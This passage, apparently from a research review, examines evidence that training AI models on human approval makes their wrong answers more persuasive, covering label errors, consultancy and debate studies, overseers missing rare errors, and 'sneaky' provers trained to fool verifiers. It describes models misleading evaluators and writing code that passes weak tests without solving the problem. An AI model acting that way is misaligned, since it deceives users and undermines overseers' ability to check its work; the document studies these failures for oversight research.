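METR mainly studied whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI models, mixed with human patches, without knowing which were which. Averaged over five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would have merged. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before. After adjusting for this, METR estimates the difference at about 24 points.

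Some of this difference reflects code quality rather than correctness. Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor. A poorly written patch that fixes the bug counts as correct by the standard of the RLHF experiments, even though a maintainer would reject it. But maintainers also found patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, and an experiment that relied on the tests would have counted these as correct.

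The 68% is also a reason for caution about using a single expert's verdict as the gold label, since these maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. The review was somewhat artificial because they lacked the automated checks they normally use, and on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. They seem to have agreed fairly well on the quality of a patch, but less well on whether to accept it.

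### Readers' votes

The writer of each question in QuALITY and a group of untimed readers voted on its gold label, with three readers for each training question and five for each of the others. The writer's vote could not break a tie. Pang and colleagues report that the writer's intended answer differed from the final label in about 4% of cases.

Another estimate comes from the fresh readers mentioned earlier, whose majority vote disagreed with the gold label on 6.5% of questions. Some of those disagreements must be the fresh readers' own mistakes, so 6.5% is probably too high, unless both groups misread some questions in the same way.

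If the gold label is wrong, the true answer is probably the popular alternative that Wen and colleagues kept alongside it. The error would then swap the right and wrong answers, rather than leave the question with no right answer.

Other reading benchmarks have far more errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found problems with up to 30% of the reading-comprehension questions. Most of these questions had acceptable answers that nobody had listed, which is much less of a problem in a multiple-choice test. They inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the official answer, so they would have missed any ambiguous question that every model read in the official way, and their counts are lower bounds.

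### Experts' answers

Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a reference answer that an expert wrote, but sometimes other answers are also correct. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) looked at answers that didn't match the reference but that human raters considered correct. Among those that raters called "definitely correct", the reference was wrong in 2% of cases, and in 20% the question was ambiguous about which person, thing or event it meant.

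Even experts make mistakes on very hard questions. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written by mathematicians and reviewed by other mathematicians. When Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The overall share of problems with errors was 42%, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

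So two rounds of expert review had missed most of the errors. This matters for experiments on persuasive wrong answers because the hardest tasks are the most concerning, and their gold labels are probably the least reliable.

### How label errors change the false positive rate

Suppose that a share q of the outputs labelled wrong are in fact right. Evaluators approve a share f of the outputs that are truly wrong and a share h of those that are truly right. The experiment then reports

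measured false positive rate = (1 − q)f + qh

Suppose evaluators approve 40% of wrong outputs (f) and 80% of right ones (h), and 100 outputs are labelled wrong. If 10% of those are actually right (q), evaluators approve 36 of the 90 wrong outputs and 8 of the 10 right ones, so the measured rate is 44%. If q is 30%, they approve 28 of the 70 wrong outputs and 24 of the 30 right ones, so the measured rate is 52%. The measured rate is 8 points higher in the second case, although the wrong answers are no more persuasive.

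Weak tests have the opposite effect. Suppose that evaluators approve 40% of the wrong programs that fail at least one test, but 80% of the wrong programs that pass them all. The higher figure is plausible because a program that passes 34 tests will probably also pass the evaluator's three. The experiment counts those programs as correct, so they are excluded from the measured false positive rate. If training increases their share of all wrong programs from 10% to 30%, the true false positive rate rises from 44% to 52%, but the measured rate stays at 40%.

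| What training changes (invented numbers) | True false positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| More right outputs labelled wrong (10% → 30%) | 40% → 40% | 44% → 52% |
| More wrong outputs labelled right (10% → 30%) | 44% → 52% | 40% → 40% |
| Wrong outputs become more persuasive, label errors stay at q = 10% | 40% → 60% | 44% → 62% |

In the last row, the labels are as bad after training as before. The measured rate is too high both times, but most of the error cancels out in the subtraction. The measured effect is slightly too small, 18 points instead of 20, because the measured change is (1 − q) times the change in f plus q times the change in h. If q stays the same, label errors can create a false rise only if evaluators start to approve more right answers.

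### Label errors that depend on the model

Correcting FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist. We would expect this if the faulty answers had lowered all the models' scores about equally.

SWE-bench Verified is a less reassuring case. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Another model could write an equally good solution and fail the tests, so whether a solution is labelled correct depends partly on the model's training data.

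The errors in test-based labels might also grow as models improve. In METR's data, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments grew by 9.6 points per year, with a standard error of 5.5. But when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the gap grew by 4.1 points per year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

The model's accuracy affects q even if the labels don't change. Suppose that 5% of two-option questions have the wrong label and that the model is equally accurate on those and on the rest. If the model is right half the time, 5% of the outputs labelled wrong are actually right. If it is right 90% of the time, the figure is 32%, because the model makes few real mistakes but just as many labels are faulty. At 99%, it is 84%. A study of how often people accept a very accurate model's wrong answers could therefore mostly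 measure how often they accept right ones. In practice, Vendrow and colleagues found that more than half of the models' apparent failures on most of their fifteen benchmarks came from faulty questions or labels.

So if training makes a model more accurate, the measured false positive rate tends to rise for this reason alone. With f and h as above, a model that goes from 50% to 90% accuracy would seem about 11 points more persuasive when wrong. The reading experiments avoid this because Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions must have chosen the same one, and any error in the label affects them equally.

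### Are the published effects large enough?

The false positive rates on the reading questions rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points. Since q was the same before and after training, label errors probably made these figures slightly too small. If q was 6.5% and evaluators' approval of right answers didn't change, the true increases were about 26 and 25 points. Label errors could explain the whole increase only if at least 23% of the answers labelled wrong were right and evaluators went from approving none of those to approving all of them, and nothing known about QuALITY makes that plausible.

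Chance is a bigger concern than the faulty labels. Each rate comes from about 100 questions, so if each output received one verdict, the difference between two rates has a standard error of roughly 7 points. That is several times the labels' likely effect, but small compared with 24 points.

The programming result is more vulnerable to correct answers being marked wrong. The model can write quite different programs for the same problem before and after training, and when both fail the tests, one might still be correct. Suppose the tests rejected no correct programs before training and evaluators approve 80% of correct ones. To explain the whole rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, 36% of the programs that failed the tests after training would have to be correct. Even if evaluators approved every correct program, 26% would have to be.

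Training probably pushed q in the other direction. The reward came from two of the actual tests, so the model had an incentive to produce output in the form that the tests accept. Wen and colleagues print test results for four of their examples, in which the wrong programs written after training passed between 27% and 45% of the tests. A correct program that failed one overly strict test would usually pass most of the others. Researchers could check this more thoroughly by recalculating the false positive rate using only programs that failed at least half of their tests.

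Weak tests are more likely than strict ones to have distorted the programming result, and they would mostly have hidden part of the effect. Training may well have increased the number of wrong programs that passed all the tests. True correctness could then have fallen while measured correctness stayed about the same, and the gap between approval and correctness would be wider than reported.

An evaluator who found a real bug that all the tests had missed would have disagreed with the gold label, and so would have been marked wrong and paid less for a correct judgement. This can't have happened often, because the evaluators wrote only a few simple tests, but it would matter more if the experiment were repeated with professional testers.

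### Partly right programs and badly argued answers

Both tasks marked each answer as either correct or incorrect, so a program that failed one test counted the same as one that failed them all. If training had turned programs that failed most tests into programs that failed only a few, evaluators would have had some reason to approve more of them, and it would be misleading to call the increase in approvals persuasion.

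The four printed examples don't settle this. In two of them, the later program passed more tests than the earlier one (26.8% against 0%, and 44.7% against 34.2%). In the other two (the case described earlier and one with 32.6% against 58.1%), the later program passed fewer, yet the evaluators approved it and rejected the earlier one. This is good evidence of persuasion in those two cases. But Wen and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, and they don't report the average share of tests that wrong programs passed before and after training. With that figure, one could compare approval between programs that are about equally wrong.

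The harm in approving a partly correct program depends on what the program is used for. Someone who needs a script for a list of fifty names may lose nothing if it fails on a list of a million. Rare inputs often matter most in programming contests and in software that strangers will attack.

On the reading questions, an answer is labelled correct if the model chose the right option, even if it supported that choice with an invented quotation. The evaluators were also asked which option was correct, not whether the argument was sound, so their verdicts and the labels concern the same thing. But an invented quotation can mislead a reader about the story even when the chosen option is right.

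If an output had to be right for good reasons to count as correct, the effect would remain but be less than half as large. With most of each story missing, even the model's right choices were largely guesses with made-up support, so nearly all outputs would count as wrong both before and after training. The false positive rate would then be almost the same as overall approval, which rose by 6.0 points under the task-specific reward and 9.4 under the general one. The definition of a correct answer therefore affects the reading results more than any plausible number of labelling mistakes would. The 6.0 and 9.4 are only rough guides, though, because evaluators asked about the quality of the argument might have approved fewer outputs in the first place.

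### When labels and evaluators share a blind spot

As with the First Proof referees, if the people who set the gold labels share a mistake, it becomes the official answer. A model that repeats the mistake counts as right, and so does an evaluator who accepts it. The mistake doesn't show up in any of the measures, and it is most likely on questions where people are easiest to mislead.

Pang and colleagues may have made this slightly worse by paying untimed readers a $0.50 bonus when their answer matched the majority's. This gave readers a reason to choose the answer they expected others to choose when a question was doubtful. The APPS tests have a similar weakness if the people who wrote them overlooked the same unusual inputs as the evaluators did. Automatically generated tests partly avoid this because nobody has to think of the right input, but they are only possible for tasks where a computer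 can check the answer.

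## Do the tasks studied represent the tasks of concern?

Even with perfect labels and specialists who have plenty of time, an experiment can score evaluators only on questions with known answers. Nobody can readily check the tasks that matter most, so researchers would still be measuring the effect on other tasks.

The two kinds of task also differ in how developers can train on them. Where an answer key exists, developers can use it as the reward, and in the main experiment this made the false positive rate rise much less than rewarding approval did. They need to rely on approval mainly where they have no key. Researchers need a key to measure the problem, so they have to study it on tasks where developers could largely avoid it.

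### What an answer key implies about the question

Applying results from tasks with answer keys to tasks without them assumes that an evaluator's verdict depends on what the evaluator knows, sees and has time to do, not on whether a key exists. This is nearly obvious for a single question, since evaluators never see the key. It is more doubtful for whole sets of questions, because questions with keys also have one definite answer, and a person could find evidence against the wrong answers, even if a particular evaluator doesn't.

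The assumption fails when that contradicting evidence doesn't exist or nobody can get it. If a model predicts the effects of a merger, for example, no document settles whether the prediction is right. People might be easier to mislead about such a question because nothing contradicts a wrong answer, or harder to mislead because they know the question is open and withhold judgement. We can't learn which is true from experiments on stories and short programs.

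The tasks studied are also less varied than the number of papers suggests. Bowman, Parrish and their colleagues used QuALITY, as did Wen and colleagues and two studies of debate between experts, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Wen and colleagues also reused data from both debate studies. The 531 examples that first taught their reading model to argue came from the 2023 study, and the human evaluations behind the task-specific reward came from the 2024 study. Debaters in the 2023 study argued for wrong answers as well as right ones, so if the 531 examples included both, the model had been trained to defend wrong answers before RLHF began.

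### Two options instead of four

Wen and colleagues kept only the right option and the most popular wrong one, which affects the false positive rate in two opposite ways. The wrong answer is always tempting, and this raises the rate. But evaluators can see both options and know that one is right, so even if they can't fault the model's argument, they may reject it because the other option looks better, and this lowers the rate. Someone who asks a chatbot an open question has no second option to compare with the answer.

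The cut to two options also limits what training can change. On an open question, a model can become more convincing by arguing better or by choosing a more believable wrong answer, but with two options it can only argue better. If the plausibility of the three wrong options for each question followed a bell curve, the most plausible would be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above one picked at random. Keeping the most popular wrong option gives the model most of that advantage before training starts. The reading experiments therefore probably show a higher false positive rate than open questions would, but a smaller rise in that rate after training. The programming task did not have this restriction, because the model could write any program.

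### Who can see the evidence

In the tasks of concern, the model usually has more information or skill than the person checking it. Researchers often imitate this with consultancy, where one expert, human or model, argues for an answer and a less informed judge decides whether to accept it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used consultancy with model judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The studies differ a good deal in what information the expert and the judge could see.

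| Experiment | What the model or consultant saw | What the evaluator saw |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | About a tenth of the story | The whole story, for three minutes |
| Bowman and colleagues, reading | The story | The whole story, for five minutes |
| Michael and colleagues | The whole story | Only the passages quoted to them |
| Kenton and colleagues, reading | The whole article | Only the passages quoted to them |
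| Kenton and colleagues, other tasks | The question and any image | The same |

In the main reading experiment, the evaluators had access to far more of the story than the model did, and the reward model had access to none of it. This reverses the usual situation, in which the model has more information than its evaluators.

These differences affect which tricks can work. Michael and colleagues' interface highlighted genuine quotations, so a dishonest consultant could not pass off an invented one. But the consultant could leave evidence out, and in 52% of the judges' mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could search the story themselves, which makes hiding evidence harder, but nothing marked the model's inventions as false. Neither experiment covers a model that could both hide evidence and invent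 it because it has read far more than its user and nobody checks its quotations.

### Asking the model questions

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged a finished output and could not question the model. Users usually can, which might expose wrong answers. Michael and colleagues let judges question a consultant, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges could ask questions for as long as they liked, with a small penalty to their score, and sessions lasted about four rounds. The participants were 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters. They served as consultants in 96 sessions, and GPT-4 did in another 76.

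| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% |

(The 88% follows from the judges' overall accuracy of 74%, if the human consultants defended the wrong answer in half of the sessions.)

Questioning did not stop skilled people from misleading the judges fairly often. GPT-4 was much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, perhaps because judges caught it in clumsy lies or got it to argue for the other side. Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4's training for honesty may explain part of the gap. The comparison is also loose, because they added the GPT-4 sessions partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

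Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one and three rounds of consultancy or debate, but their judges were models. Bowman's participants gained a lot from asking for quotations they could check. Questioning seems to help more when it produces something the evaluator can verify than when it only produces more argument. If so, the single verdict in the main experiment exaggerates the effect for users who know what to ask for, but perhaps not by much for anyone else.

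### When the model chooses its own side

A deployed model is right more often than a consultant that must defend a wrong answer half the time, and it gives its wrong answers because they are its own best guesses. In a 2024 forum post, *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger proposed letting the model choose which side to argue for. Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and equally strong or weaker models as judges.

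The researchers reused existing sessions, selecting those in which the answer assigned to the consultant matched the one it gave when asked directly. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions in the reading tasks, 84% in tasks such as mathematics, logic and science, and 71% in a task with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

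If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's approval is no evidence that an answer is right. For example, if the judge accepts 90% of both and the consultant is right 84% of the time, the judge will be right about 77% of the time, compared with 84% for always agreeing. A second model arguing for the other side helped the judges notice when the consultant was wrong, but also made them doubt it more when it was right.

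The judges did worse when the consultant argued for its own mistakes than when it argued for wrong answers assigned without regard to difficulty. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge struggles with them too. A model may also argue better for an answer it would have given anyway, which would fit with GPT-4 performing poorly when told to defend wrong answers. Either way, experiments that assign wrong answers at random probably underestimate how convincing a capable model's own mistakes are.

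This result covers more subjects than any of the human studies. However, Kenton and colleagues did not train the consultant on the judges' verdicts, so they could not measure whether such training makes its wrong answers more convincing.

### Which mistakes the main experiment counted

Wen and colleagues' reading model had close to chance accuracy, so its mistakes must have been spread almost at random over easy and hard questions, much like those of a consultant with an assigned side. A capable model's mistakes would have been on harder questions, so the same evaluators might well have accepted a larger share of them.

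For the same reason, limiting the false positive rate to questions that both versions got wrong matters little here. It would matter more if the experiment were repeated with a model that improves. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired run, accuracy reached 72%, so at most 28% of the questions could count towards the rate, and they would be harder than average. The rate would also exclude questions that the model got wrong only after training, where training might have taught it to prefer a persuasive answer to a right one.

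The other published figures depend on how Wen and colleagues weighted their sample. They state in a footnote that they had earlier focused on a different set of questions in the human study, but they do not explain why the focus changed, either there or in the appendix. The weighting also makes the estimates less precise. Suppose that on half of all questions only one of the two versions would be right, as would happen if each were right half the time, independently of the other. Each of the 50 sampled questions of this kind would then count four times as much as each of the other 200, and the estimates would be only about as precise as those from 160 questions drawn at random. The weighting affects approval and the evaluation error rate. The false positive rate needs no such weights, which is another reason to rely on it most.

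The sampling also ensured that about half of the outputs evaluators saw were wrong, however often the model was wrong in general.

### When wrong answers are rare

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But people who use a good model get wrong answers much less than half the time. Recchia and colleagues came closer to ordinary use, with a model that was right on 75% of questions.

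A sensible evaluator should approve answers more readily as the model gets better. Suppose the invented evaluator from earlier, with a d′ of 1.09, sets the threshold to make as few mistakes as possible. The last column shows what happens if training then makes wrong answers look half a unit better and the evaluator, who doesn't know this, keeps the same threshold.

| Model right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
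|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 48% |
| 75% | 94% | 68% | 83% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | 98% |

When the model is right 90% of the time, this evaluator accepts nearly every wrong answer. It is right to do so, because stricter checking would reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Training then raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by only about 5 points, instead of 19, because the rate has little room to rise. An experiment in which half of the outputs are wrong could therefore understate how often people accept an accurate model's mistakes and overstate how much training increases that rate.

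Real people probably adjust less than this. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automated advice as it becomes more reliable, but not as much as its reliability warrants.

Research on visual search supports the general pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (an average effect of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller, because the less precise studies found the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication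 bias.

Expertise made no detectable difference in that analysis. Radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as hard to reduce. Adding evaluators may not help much either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that annotators who see the same low rate of targets tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out.

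Feedback makes it harder to compare participants with AI users. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets. Users who seldom learn whether an answer was right might therefore become less complacent than the laboratory figures suggest, or start objecting to trivial faults once serious ones become rare.

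### Rare errors in AI output

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy of a mock AI system. In one experiment, 208 people looked for a T among similar shapes while the system drew a box around the supposed T. The system was right on between 50% and 95% of images.

When the system boxed the wrong shape, people only had to look inside the box to notice. They nearly always noticed with a system that was often wrong, but significantly less often with one that was right 95% of the time. When the system overlooked a T, people found the T less than 70% of the time at every level of accuracy, and less often than people who had no AI help. A follow-up with systems that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time found only a slight, statistically insignificant decline in how many errors people noticed.

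This modestly supports the idea that people miss more of an accurate system's errors. Participants received no feedback, which should have weakened the effect, and people in the 95% group saw only two errors of each type. The errors were also simulated, so they were not concentrated on harder images. A better language model makes fewer mistakes and, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, makes them on harder questions. Both changes could make its mistakes harder to catch.

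People may not know how often a system is wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants used a diagnostic system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Their trust in it fell somewhat, but only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when asked directly. Users could similarly keep trusting a model after an update that made its answers more polished but no more accurate.

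### Open-ended answers and agents' work

Wen and colleagues say they didn't study open-ended questions or engineering programming. Several later studies use tasks closer to these, but none compares a model before and after training on approval.

Unlike in QuALITY, people often already have opinions on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 less accurately after talking to one AI system than after watching two argue. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence also rose more with one system than with two (20.0% against 9.9%).

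Researchers can partly get round the need for an answer key by planting errors in otherwise sound work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments, a d′ of about 1.1, so they could tell good assessments from bad ones, but not well. They seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without. Planted errors are not optimised to win approval, however, so they may be easier to spot than the mistakes that survive RLHF.

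*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, a program that carries out long coding tasks by itself. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who wrote a few simple tests, behaved similarly, which suggests that the weakness exploited in the programming experiment also exists in larger projects. This matters in practice because 74% of the 86 deployed systems in a survey the paper cites relied mainly on human evaluation.

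*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the opposite tendency in models that check other models' work. Elaborate records of how a system had reached its result made some overseers reject correct work, but did not make overseers miss more errors. However, the tasks concerned compliance with rules, and the evidence of any error was always in view. The result fits the idea that persuasion matters less when the evaluator doesn't have to search for contradicting evidence, but we can infer little from it about tasks where that evidence is hard to find.

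### Where the effect has been shown

| Kind of task | Do evaluators accept wrong answers? | Does training on approval make this worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions about a story | Yes, both people and models | Shown with people, for a model that lacked most of the story. Partly contradicted by the repaired run, which did not test persuasion |
| Short algorithmic programs | Yes, people | Shown, with ten evaluators |
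| School mathematics | Yes, models | Shown with small models and model judges |
| Science, logic and image questions | Yes, weak model judges | Not tested in these studies |
| Contested factual claims | Yes, people | Not tested in these studies |
| Expert assessments and agents' code | Yes, people | Not tested in these studies |

The evidence in the middle column gives good reason to expect that people will accept wrong answers on many kinds of task. The right-hand column contains much less evidence, and its results with human evaluators come from a single paper. Those results plausibly extend to open-ended work where people rely on quick, predictable checks, as the programming evaluators did and as the people overseeing the coding agent seem to have done. Extending them is harder to justify where a decisive check takes little effort or where users have learned to expect mistakes.

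## Do stronger models make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues' experiment does not show whether stronger models make wrong answers more convincing, because the researchers did not vary model size. Its two models both dated from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters. Other studies compare weaker models with stronger ones, but few of them measured how often people accept wrong answers.

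### What "stronger" can mean

People call a model stronger when it has more parameters, when developers have trained it for longer on feedback, when it does more computation before answering, or when it belongs to a newer generation. More parameters tend to bring knowledge and fluency, but it is training on feedback that particularly teaches a model to please evaluators. Developers can use extra computation to find the right answer or to find the most convincing argument. A newer generation usually differs from the old one in all of these respects, so comparing generations doesn't show which difference mattered.

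A stronger model tends to make its mistakes on harder questions, so people may accept a larger share of them even if the model argues no better. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by assigning every model the same wrong answers to defend, although a model may defend assigned answers less convincingly than its own mistakes.

### Consultants who win more often

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also assigned models the answers they argued for. Judges chose between two answers to a QuALITY question without seeing the story it was about. In consultancy, one model argued for its assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while in debate two models argued for opposite answers. As in Michael and colleagues' study, a tool marked genuine quotations from the story.

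The researchers varied the models' strength by changing the underlying model and by giving it more computation. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of its argument and a second model picks the one it rates most likely to persuade the judge. The gains levelled off at about 16 versions. Like RLHF, best-of-N sampling selects for approval, but it can only choose among arguments the model would already have produced. RLHF changes the model itself, so it could make the arguments more persuasive than best-of-N sampling can.

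As consultants became stronger, the judge (GPT-4-Turbo) agreed with them more often and became less accurate. Some of the drop in accuracy follows arithmetically from the higher agreement. If half of the assigned answers are wrong, a judge who agrees with 80% of them must be mistaken about at least 30%. But the researchers also found that the selection helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer. They suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so they have more room to improve when defending wrong answers.

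Even this doesn't prove that the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and that better writing makes both look 0.4 standard deviations better. The judge now accepts about 95% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. Wrong answers gain more because approval of right answers had little room left to rise. Accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, although d′ is unchanged.

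In debate, by contrast, judges became more accurate as debaters became stronger. Models that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. An opponent can produce the quotation that a dishonest consultant would leave out, and a stronger opponent is presumably better at finding it. So whether greater persuasive skill helps or harms depends on whether someone equally skilled is arguing for the other side, and most people who ask a chatbot a question hear only one side.

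The human part of the study used only the strongest set-up, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions each. The accuracy rates of these people and the model judges were as follows.

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human and model judges both did better with debate, but the falling trend in consultancy was measured only with a model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, because the human judges never saw a weaker consultant. The human judges were also 24 points more accurate than the model judges in consultancy, so whatever swayed GPT-4-Turbo may have swayed them much less. Judges in Michael and colleagues' earlier study, who questioned an ordinary GPT-4 consultant, were right about 80% of the time. This is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because the two groups of judges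 differed in many ways.

A further test suggests that the stronger consultants were exploiting the free text of their arguments. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw quotations with arguments, and worst when they saw arguments without checked quotations. Free text helped the side that was wrong, and a better writer should gain more from it. A user who reads a chatbot's answer without marked quotations is in the same position as the judges who did worst.

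### From no answer to a wrong one

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. (This is a different Zhou from the one who trained a model on its own verdicts.) The tasks included addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million outputs into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant outputs included refusals and text that didn't amount to an answer.

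Larger models were right more often. They also avoided fewer questions, and often gave wrong answers instead. Among the outputs that were not correct, the share that gave a wrong answer rather than no answer grew with the computing power used in training. Instruction tuning and human feedback had a similar effect, and GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. The models that did avoid some questions did not reliably avoid the hard ones.

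A stronger model can mislead more people without making any individual answer more convincing. Suppose a weak model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and fails to answer the other 50. A stronger one answers 60 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and fails to answer 5. If people accept 40% of wrong answers from either model, they accept 8 from the first and 14 from the second. The false positive rate is the same, but the stronger model gives far fewer non-answers, which can't fool anyone.

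Most of the older models' avoidance consisted of outputs that failed to address the question, which is not evidence of caution. The tuned models did shift towards saying that they didn't know, but the shift was inconsistent and too small to make up for the general fall in avoidance.

Zhou and colleagues provide good evidence that tuned models answer when they shouldn't, but weaker evidence that human feedback is the cause. To separate the effect of training from that of size, they compared nine pairs of models, each consisting of a raw model and a tuned one with the same pretraining. Six pairs came from the BLOOM family, whose tuned versions learned from a mixture of tasks without human ratings. Only the three LLaMA-2 pairs isolate anything like RLHF, and even their tuning included other steps. The change from avoidant to incorrect answers was also less pronounced in the LLaMA family than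 in GPT, where several kinds of training changed at once.

The researchers also asked people, mostly non-experts recruited online, to label a model's output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to answer "unsure". People caught wrong answers reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to verify. With an anagram, for example, anyone can check whether the word uses the right letters. On the other tasks, people often accepted wrong answers even to questions they could recognise as difficult, and they did not become more suspicious as difficulty rose.

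Futurism, a technology news site, reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That figure could include right answers that people rejected, so it can't be read as the rate at which they accepted wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues plot the acceptance of wrong answers by difficulty, not by model, so the plot can't show whether people believed GPT-4's mistakes more readily than GPT-3's. The researchers have published the data from their human studies, so someone could sort the verdicts by model if participants saw enough outputs from each.

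### Correct solutions that people cannot follow

A model can also become less convincing as it gets stronger at a task. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

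To measure the effect on readers, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of the model's training, with 45 seconds for each and no scratch paper or calculator. They later dropped four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong solutions when these came from the start of training. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, most of all on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

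This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which rewarding correctness misled evaluators much less than rewarding approval did, but the two studies used different measures. Kirchner's contractors may have become less accurate because they rejected correct solutions they couldn't follow, and the published accuracy doesn't separate this mistake from accepting wrong solutions. An unreadable solution is hard to check, but it isn't obviously persuasive. Kirchner's training may also have moved the model's solutions further from ordinary human writing than Wen's did.

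Kirchner and colleagues then trained for legibility and correctness together. The procedure has two players and repeats over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing.
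4. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and that the verifier finds convincing.
5. The verifier for the next round trains on examples that include the new solutions, so that it learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessor.

By the last round, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before any training, and the model had become considerably more accurate, though still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". They think it may be avoidable if one model first works out the answer without having to make its reasoning easy to follow, and a second model then writes the explanation.

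The sneaky solutions are more relevant to our question. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones typically had a single flaw, such as one sentence turned into the wrong equation. People became worse at judging them from round to round. This is direct but tentative evidence that a model trained to fool a small verifier also becomes better at fooling people. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

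The same pilot included solutions from a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier, not for being correct. This is the nearest equivalent to Wen and colleagues' training. In each round the model's accuracy fell below 20% as it learned to exploit the verifier, yet people's ability to judge its solutions did not change significantly from round to round. The pilot had too few people and too flawed a design for this to be strong evidence either way, though it is a reminder that solutions that fool a small model may not fool a person.

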